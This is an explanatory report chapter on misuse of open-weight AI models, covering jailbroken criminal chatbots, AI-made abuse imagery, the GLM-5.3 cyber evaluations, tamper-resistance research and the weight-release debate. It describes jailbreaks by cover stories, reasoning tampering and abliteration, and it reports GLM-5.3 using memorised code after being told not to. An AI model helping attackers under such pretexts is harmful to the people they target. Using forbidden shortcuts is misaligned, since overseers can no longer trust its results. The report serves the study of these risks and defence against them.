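Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories. Evidence of harm elsewhere comes from recorded crimes, tests of what a corrupted model can do, and forecasts. People often quote these three kinds of evidence as if they were interchangeable. Crime records are strongest for sexual images and weak for cyberattacks, the subject of most recent tests.

### Criminal chatbots

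In 2023, a seller on a hacking forum began offering WormGPT, advertised as a chatbot without ethical limits. It was supposedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and trained further on material about malware. That July, the email security company SlashNext had it write an email pressing an employee to pay a false invoice, a common fraud, and found the result persuasive. In August, the journalist Brian Krebs identified WormGPT's maker, a Portuguese programmer, and the service closed soon afterwards.

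Other sellers reused the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products called WormGPT and found that both were existing models with new instructions, so customers were essentially paying for a jailbreak. One ran on xAI's hosted Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. That November, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a WormGPT 4 that cost $50 a month.

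Sales of these products are well documented. How they were built is less certain, because the claims about GPT-J and malware training came from the seller. Almost nothing is known about how much crime they caused, since a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. Both the sellers and the companies that sell protection against these products have a reason to exaggerate.

Good open-weight models may make such products unnecessary. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June 2026 that criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said attackers could now build their own versions of the tools they used to buy. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had seen the forum discussions, said that many AI-made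 attacks in real use "just aren't that good right now" and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

### Sexual images of real people and children

The best-documented harm comes from image generators. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight image model on photographs of a particular person so that it produces new pictures of them. This often creates a small file of additional weights, like those that remove a language model's refusals. But this training adds an ability, because the original model usually couldn't produce that person's likeness.

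In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the variants targeted women, including some with small social media followings, and many were intended for making sexual images.

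The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, investigated one dark web forum for its 2023 report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The IWF also described offenders fine-tuning models on pictures of known victims, so a child whose abuse ended years ago can appear in new images.

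The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. About 65% of the 2025 videos were in the most severe category under UK law. Some of the increase may reflect where analysts looked, but a rise of more than 260-fold is too large to be explained by that alone.

Trained analysts assess this material against a legal definition, so there is little doubt that the harm is real. They usually can't tell which model made an image or whether someone had retrained that model. The IWF noted that offenders can download everything they need and work offline, where no provider can detect them.

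### Crimes that investigators have traced

Police can sometimes fill that gap by examining a suspect's computer. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make sexual images of children. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that shared AI-generated abuse images. These cases link suspects to images, and the Wisconsin case also links one to a specific model, but they don't show that each suspect had retrained a model or removed its safeguards.

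The crimes that investigators have traced to language models mostly involve hosted models. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man who had used ordinary chatbots to help write ransomware. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The attackers had jailbroken the hosted model by telling it that it was doing defensive work for a security company. There seems to be no comparable public case of a serious crime traced to an abliterated language model.

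Anthropic could describe its case in detail because it had records of the conversations. Outsiders can't check its conclusion about the Chinese state, but the company was well placed to know how the attackers had used Claude. Nobody keeps equivalent records for a model running on a criminal's own computer. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, has pointed out that public information links most known attacks to closed models. That is a fair description of the public record, but attacks that a provider could see are more likely to appear in it.

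### The assessments of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the most important test so far of what an open-weight model could add to cyberattacks. Z.ai trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

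In September, Anthropic and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published separate assessments that measured how well the model could write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into or take control of a system. Anthropic compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April and withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. This is a demanding comparison, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in this ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports both sets of results.

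| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: full control of how an open-source program runs | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI: ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US result: 100% |
| CAISI: ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits | 9.4% | Best US result: 44.4% |

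On Anthropic's first test, the two models succeeded in 12.2% and 13.7% of attempts, a difference that chance could easily explain. CAISI's results make GLM-5.3 look much weaker, partly because CAISI gave credit for partial success and counted the best of three attempts at each task, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

The two assessments agree more closely than the table suggests. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and placed it about four months behind the best US models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months after Mythos Preview, so both assessments imply a lag of about four months.

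Anthropic had a researcher use GLM-5.3 to search a popular browser for flaws for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack after eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

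In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests. A cover story about an authorised exercise worked 64% of the time, tampering with the start of the model's written reasoning worked 92% of the time, and abliteration always worked. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The simulation ran no code, so these rates measure how often GLM-5.3 agreed to help, not whether the cyberattacks would have succeeded.

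Removing the refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 graphics-processor hours, which cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Both figures are higher than the $200 Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2, but only one person has to pay for the modification. On three standard sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with almost no loss of ability. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days. Running one still requires data-centre hardware, which users can rent.

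Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't release the weights of its own models, so it benefits if customers and governments consider open-weight models dangerous. Vonk points out that Anthropic's report described GLM-5.3 as having no "meaningful safeguards" without mentioning Z.ai's two-week delay. He accepts that both accounts can be true, since whatever Z.ai added could be removed.

The main findings also have support from outside Anthropic. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Irregular, an AI security company, tested the officially released version on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, as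 Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

In a separate exercise, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful attempts they examined, the model used its memory of the original code, which can reveal the changes. It kept doing this even when they explicitly prohibited it. Closed models have also used memorised code. Results on known flaws may therefore overstate how well models find new ones, but memory can't explain the previously unknown browser flaws found in Anthropic's test.

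### How far open-weight models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the delay more systematically, though before GLM-5.3 came out. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the delay was six to ten months.

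The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks. One of these, a 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far in the simulated attacks as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6.

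AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders. But the researchers hadn't tuned their methods to get the most out of the open-weight models, so they may have slightly underestimated these models. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal.

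Open-weight models were also cheaper. One long attack run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview for this reason, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But a delay in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. CAISI's ExploitGym results suggest that a four-month delay can mean a large difference when closed models are improving quickly. AISI's estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities.

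### Forecasts and the missing attacks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe".

On 6 October Lambert argued that events had not supported the strongest of these warnings. People had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have led to more incidents but that the world would have been "more or less fine".

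Later that month, a run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software became known as "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, but said he was nervous about it. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly change in how the whole industry handles software.

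His narrower observation still seems to hold, since no public report appears to trace a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The wave of disclosures doesn't settle the question, because a vulnerability becomes public when someone reports it, often a defender, and defenders have also been using AI to search for flaws.

How much this silence shows depends on how often investigators could identify the model. Suppose they have a probability *q* of publicly tracing any one serious attack to GLM-5.3. If there have been *n* such attacks and each is traced independently, the chance that none has come to light is

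(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* were 50%, the chance that five attacks would all stay untraced would be only about 3%. If it were 10%, the chance would be 59%. The real value is unknown but probably low, because investigators normally recover malicious code and network records, which may not show which model helped write the code. Criminals may also wait months before using an exploit, and victims may not notice a break-in or may keep it quiet.

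The lack of reports is much stronger evidence against a disaster than against a moderate rise in crime. If attackers had shut down hospitals and power grids across several countries, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible, but dozens of extra thefts could go unnoticed among the thefts that happen anyway. Lambert's observation therefore weakens Wiblin's prediction more than Anthropic's, which was vaguer and set no date.

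### Marginal risk

Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would leave open whether the attacker could have done the same without it. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If *H* is the harm from an attack, *p*₀ its probability without the model and *p*₁ its probability with it, the expected added harm is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks rests on the same idea.

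In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that much research on misuse had measured what models could do without comparing it with what existing tools could do. They found considerable added risk from sexual images made without consent, which had previously taken more skill and time to produce. They judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time.

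That second judgement now looks out of date. In Anthropic's test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.2 never succeeded, while GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time. GLM-5.3 therefore gave anyone with suitable hardware an ability that the previous downloadable model lacked. A moderately skilled criminal probably gains more from this than a well-funded state, which already has experts and may have strong models of its own. This is especially true when a company has published a fix that many of its customers haven't installed yet. A working attack on a known flaw costs $20, so those customers have less time to install the fix.

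An exploit is also only one part of a crime. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI using GLM-5.3 to build a Firefox attack that could steal files from anyone who visited a particular website. A criminal would still have to set up the site, attract victims and profit from the stolen files. Defenders can use the same model to find the flaw first, which reduces the harm but doesn't help people whose software nobody updates.

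Removing GLM-5.3's refusals may add less risk than releasing the model did. The official version refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Anthropic's cover story worked nearly two-thirds of the time without any change to the weights. Removing refusals matters most for openly criminal requests, which the official version usually refused.

There is less evidence on biological weapons. In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared teams planning a simulated biological attack with and without access to language models, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Developers were more worried about later models, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. These safeguards reflect the companies' uncertainty and aren't evidence that anyone had used their models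 to make a weapon.

People with good plans can still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and models have improved considerably since mid-2025.

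OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-resourced attacker might. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's hosted o3, and only slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI treated this as a reason to publish the weights. The comparison was sensible, but every release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each seemed to add little.

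The absence of known attacks is less reassuring for biological weapons than for hacking, because even a dangerous increase in risk might not lead to an attack for decades. If, hypothetically, a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, expected deaths would rise by 100 a year, but most centuries would still pass without such an attack.

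## Making safeguards hard to remove

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" because nobody can recall downloaded weights. A developer can publish a safer version later, but users don't have to switch to it. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai. Copies of Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed were circulating within days of its release.

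Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in an open-weight model, so developers can only hope to make removal too much trouble. Users can also leave out any separate filters, so the protection has to be in the weights.

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards by changing its weights. Researchers usually measure it by how many training steps (adjustments to the weights) and how much data the attacker needs, and sometimes by how much money. Ordinary safety training does badly on all three measures. Qi and colleagues undid much of it in Llama 2 with only five steps and ten examples.

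The easiest attack that works determines how resistant a model is, since attackers can choose their method. Tse and colleagues note that retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits how many people can do it. But once one of those people publishes a modified model, others can use it without retraining anything themselves.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

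The most durable safeguard so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. The filters work much like the ones developers use against planted text, but they remove accurate information about a dangerous subject. A model that never learned the information can't reveal it even after an attacker removes its refusals, so the attacker has to teach the model that information.

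O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about biology relevant to weapons. As a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related science.

The filter first searched every document for a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained too few to need further checks, and the rest were flagged. The strictest version deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and kept those that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

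The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. Measuring what they knew about the filtered subject was harder, because a model can often guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version that didn't show the model the alternative answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

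O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods could withstand.

The result is less impressive when measured in money. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $70 at roughly $2 per processor-hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's costs for GLM-5.3. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect because few people have the expertise. But nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need, and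 once a dataset exists, it can be copied as easily as a model.

### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An agent that can search the web could find such papers by itself.

The researchers point out that a person who can find a paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This is probably true for an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain the paper, and a filtered model with good general abilities might be able to do so.

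Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, while being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such facts. Filtering therefore can't make refusals themselves harder to remove.

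Results on larger models are mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that one form of filtering was ineffective for their open-weight gpt-oss models. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too weak or the approach doesn't suit larger models. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filtering. Mistakes are also expensive, because developers may discover them only after a long training run and have to start again.

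### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is particularly difficult to filter out of training, because fixing a flaw in code takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare measurement of what such filtering can achieve. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had become much better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company removed both before the release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

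Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released version on 81.0%. The older Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

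One reason may be that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it had already been through the main stage of pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. General coding practice probably also teaches a model a lot about hacking, whatever the developer removes.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models can do in cyberattacks, but did not claim to have made the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro would have beaten it without the cuts. Keeping a model behind existing ones is a reasonable way to limit added risk, but it doesn't make the model resistant to tampering. The comparison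 doesn't measure how much training would restore the missing 9.5 points. Anyone can now try to restore them, because the weights have been on Hugging Face since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Unlearning

Once a model has learned something dangerous, filtering its training data helps only if the developer retrains it from the beginning. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from an existing model, whereas refusal training only teaches the model not to share it.

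Circuit breaking is one of the strongest methods that O'Brien and colleagues tested. The developer collects harmful and harmless examples and records the model's internal activity on each. The developer then trains the model further, pushing its activity on the harmful examples in an unrelated direction while keeping its activity on the harmless ones the same. The model can no longer process the dangerous subject properly, so its answers on that subject are wrong or garbled.

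In ordinary tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The circuit-breaking protection quickly failed, and the model could answer the biology questions again. The filtered models did not improve after training on the same articles. The articles can't have taught the biology, so the model with circuit breaking must have kept that knowledge in its weights.

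Earlier work by Jain and colleagues (2023) suggests why this happens. They found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities largely unchanged. Training changes the weights only as much as needed to produce the right answers. Blocking access to a fact probably takes a smaller change than erasing it completely, and a small change is easy to reverse.

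O'Brien and colleagues also tried to overwrite knowledge by adding false biology to the training data of their filtered models. This did not help and often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Unlearning is more useful when combined with filtering. A filtered model with circuit breaking could resist answering even when the text supplied to it contained the answer, which a model with filtering alone could not do. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers suggest that a provider hosting a filtered model could let only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive material.

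### Training against a simulated attacker

Another approach is to prepare the model for fine-tuning by an attacker. The developer runs two loops during safety training. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original model so that it would still behave safely after such an attack.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, describes a method of this kind called PATCHER. Its outer loop minimises

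*α* · *L*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is all the model's weights, *δ* is the change the simulated attack made to them, and *θ* + *δ* is the model after the attack. *L* measures the model's error on a set of safe answers to harmful requests, and is low when the model is likely to give those answers. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much safety after an attack counts compared with safety before one. The researchers mostly used 0.5, because a value of 1 sometimes made the model incoherent.

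Earlier methods simulated only short attacks because they ran a new one for every outer-loop step. PATCHER reuses the *δ* from each attack for many outer-loop steps. In the main experiment, the outer loop took 15,000 steps and each simulated attack took 300. Running a new attack for each outer-loop step would have required 4.5 million attack steps, but PATCHER ran only 15 attacks, for a total of 4,500 attack steps.

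Longer simulations matter because a developer who prepares for a short attack adjusts the weights in a direction that may not help against a long one. The researchers proved that an upper bound on the error in this direction shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. In practice, the defence was weak with simulated attacks of 50 steps and improved quickly as they lengthened to 300, after which the gains were smaller.

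The method was tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker could change every weight and trained the model for 2,000 steps on a mix of harmful examples and ordinary mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate after this training on one standard set of harmful requests. TAR is an older method that also simulates attacks.

| Harmful examples used in the attack | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
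|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the collection used in the simulations | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| A second collection | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

According to the paper's summary, PATCHER cut attack success by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three sets of requests. These are relative reductions, so the 67.5% refers to a fall from 56.0% to 18.2%. All three come from attacks that used the same collection as the simulations. When attacks used the third collection, the rate fell by less than 5 percentage points. A real attacker will choose their own examples, so this smaller reduction is probably closer to what a developer should expect.

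PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. But the model still learned mathematics normally, and it became harder to jailbreak. The success rate of one automated jailbreak fell from 53.5% to 15.0%. The faster version of PATCHER took 55% longer than ordinary safety training, which a large developer could easily accept if the protection were reliable.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, try to limit how much a model learns from each harmful example. They search for weights at which small changes barely affect the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker's training makes little progress at first. They warn that any such defence is fixed in advance and may fail if the attacker trains for longer or makes larger adjustments. Because their method is for hosted fine-tuning services, it also gives suspicious examples less influence during the customer's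 training, a stage that the publisher of an open-weight model does not control.

### Why defences look stronger than they are

New methods that look strong in their inventors' tests often fail when others test them. O'Brien and colleagues, citing nine earlier studies, conclude that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistant methods within several hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. Two of those studies, by Che and colleagues and by Qi, Wei and colleagues, found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. PATCHER's creators had an interest in showing that TAR was weak, but these independent results support their finding.

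A common reason these defences fail is that they were tested against too limited an attack. Many researchers used fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights, the method Lermen and colleagues used on Llama 2. This takes less computing power than changing every weight, but it restricts what the attacker can do. In the PATCHER experiments, several defences designed against this restricted attack did little or no better than ordinary safety training when the attacker could change every weight.

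Stopping the test too early has a similar effect. If a defence delays an attack by 200 steps and the test lasts only 100, the defence seems perfect, even though the extra steps may take a real attacker only a few minutes.

An attacker can also try again with different data or a different form of training, and needs to succeed only once. An average success rate therefore makes a defence look better than it is.

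The same caution applies to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with more training than any of the earlier studies they compared, which makes their result more convincing. But they note that an attack they didn't try might recover more. Their models were also small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and were tested only on short factual questions.

### Testing the worst case before release

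No defence is certain to hold, so a developer also needs to know what would happen if it failed. Testing the model as released can't show this, because the model may refuse tasks it is able to do. In worst-case testing, the developer attacks its own model before publishing the weights, removing its refusals and training it to be as dangerous as possible, then measures the result.

The best-known example is OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, in which the retrained model remained weaker than the company's hosted o3. The researchers removed the model's refusals and also tried to improve its skills, because a serious attacker might do both. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and let the model browse the web. Web access mattered because a model can use information it never learned. For hacking, they had the model practise on security exercises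 in which it could run code.

OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach "High" capability, and the company had already judged that o3 fell below that level in both areas. It could therefore argue that releasing gpt-oss would be acceptable even if all its safeguards failed. This argument is much stronger than citing a high refusal rate, because attackers have repeatedly removed safeguards and the argument doesn't depend on stopping them.

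This kind of test depends on the developer trying hard enough. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so its test was more demanding than most outsiders could manage. But a company that wants to release a model has little reason to keep trying to make it fail, and a smaller developer may not have the resources for a thorough attempt. A high score on such a test is therefore stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score is that it is safe.

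The result also goes out of date. The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but attackers can apply training methods, data and software that didn't exist in August 2025. The provider of a hosted model could respond by retesting it and tightening its filters. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models set their limits for dangerous abilities lower from the start, because they can't add controls later.

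## The dispute over releasing model weights

A developer that can't make its safeguards permanent has to decide whether to publish its model's weights, and governments have to decide whether to allow it. The question became a public fight in the United States in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was cheaper than American models and nearly as good. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had previously tried to effectively ban foreign open models, and that Kimi K3 had revived the idea. Senior officials debated sanctions and trade bans, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

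On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposed restrictions on releasing model weights. Lawfare later counted more than 230 supporters. After Google and OpenAI signed, Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that had declined to, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The administration backed away from restrictions for the time being.

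### The case for restriction

Three days after the letter, Anthropic published *Our position on open-weights models* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them after release.

The loss of monitoring may matter as much as the loss of refusals. Tse and colleagues write that the developer of an open-weight model can't detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to a user. Anthropic needed its conversation records to reconstruct the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude. A hosted service can also add a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text or pictures as AI-generated, but people who run a model themselves can leave it out.

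Releasing a model's weights also makes them available to every kind of user at once, and the developer can't limit them to certain groups. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer.

Few people in the dispute openly defend a complete ban, and Amodei rejects one. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect his company from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

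Some opponents of open weights also make economic arguments. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes two that have little to do with safety: that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models, and that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure.

### The case for openness

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its main reply is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models that they can inspect and adapt. It adds that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

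Research on planted behaviour supports the point about detection, since auditors who could only question a model did badly both in Lamerton and Roger's tests and in Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective. Open weights let anyone search a model's internals for a backdoor, though the search may fail. Outsiders can examine a hosted model's internals only if the provider lets them.

Much of what is known about refusals also comes from open-weight models, including the work by Arditi and colleagues that led to abliteration. That research would have been hard to do without also making it possible to produce models stripped of their refusals, since both required access to the weights.

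The argument about concentrated power is strongest outside the United States and China. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those had regions with the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters. Most countries can't train a leading model, so without open weights they have to send their data to a foreign provider and accept its terms. Gomes notes that cheaper hosted models wouldn't end this dependence, because the provider would still control them.

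Companies on both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to those models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models and face price pressure from Chinese ones. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI privately lobbied to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI signed the letter. That report doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's statement, since a restriction need not be a ban.

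### How much one more model adds

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports this warning but suggests the alarm may exceed the threat, citing a July evaluation of Kimi K3 by the US and UK AI institutes. Kimi K3 was a poor guide to GLM-5.3, however. It trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on hacking tests, whereas GLM-5.3, announced only weeks later, came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

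The two sides often measure marginal risk against different baselines. A new open-weight model adds no new ability compared with the best closed model, because it is usually several months behind. But the closed model's provider can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, and few people could use Mythos Preview. For a criminal who wants to avoid being watched, the fairer comparison is with the best model that was already downloadable, and GLM-5.3 added a good deal by that standard.

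Tse and colleagues want developers to make such comparisons before release and adjust their precautions accordingly. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level would get standard tests, and one well below would get lighter checks. Because small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, they also ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models grow, so reassuring results on smaller models may not apply to larger ones.

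### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

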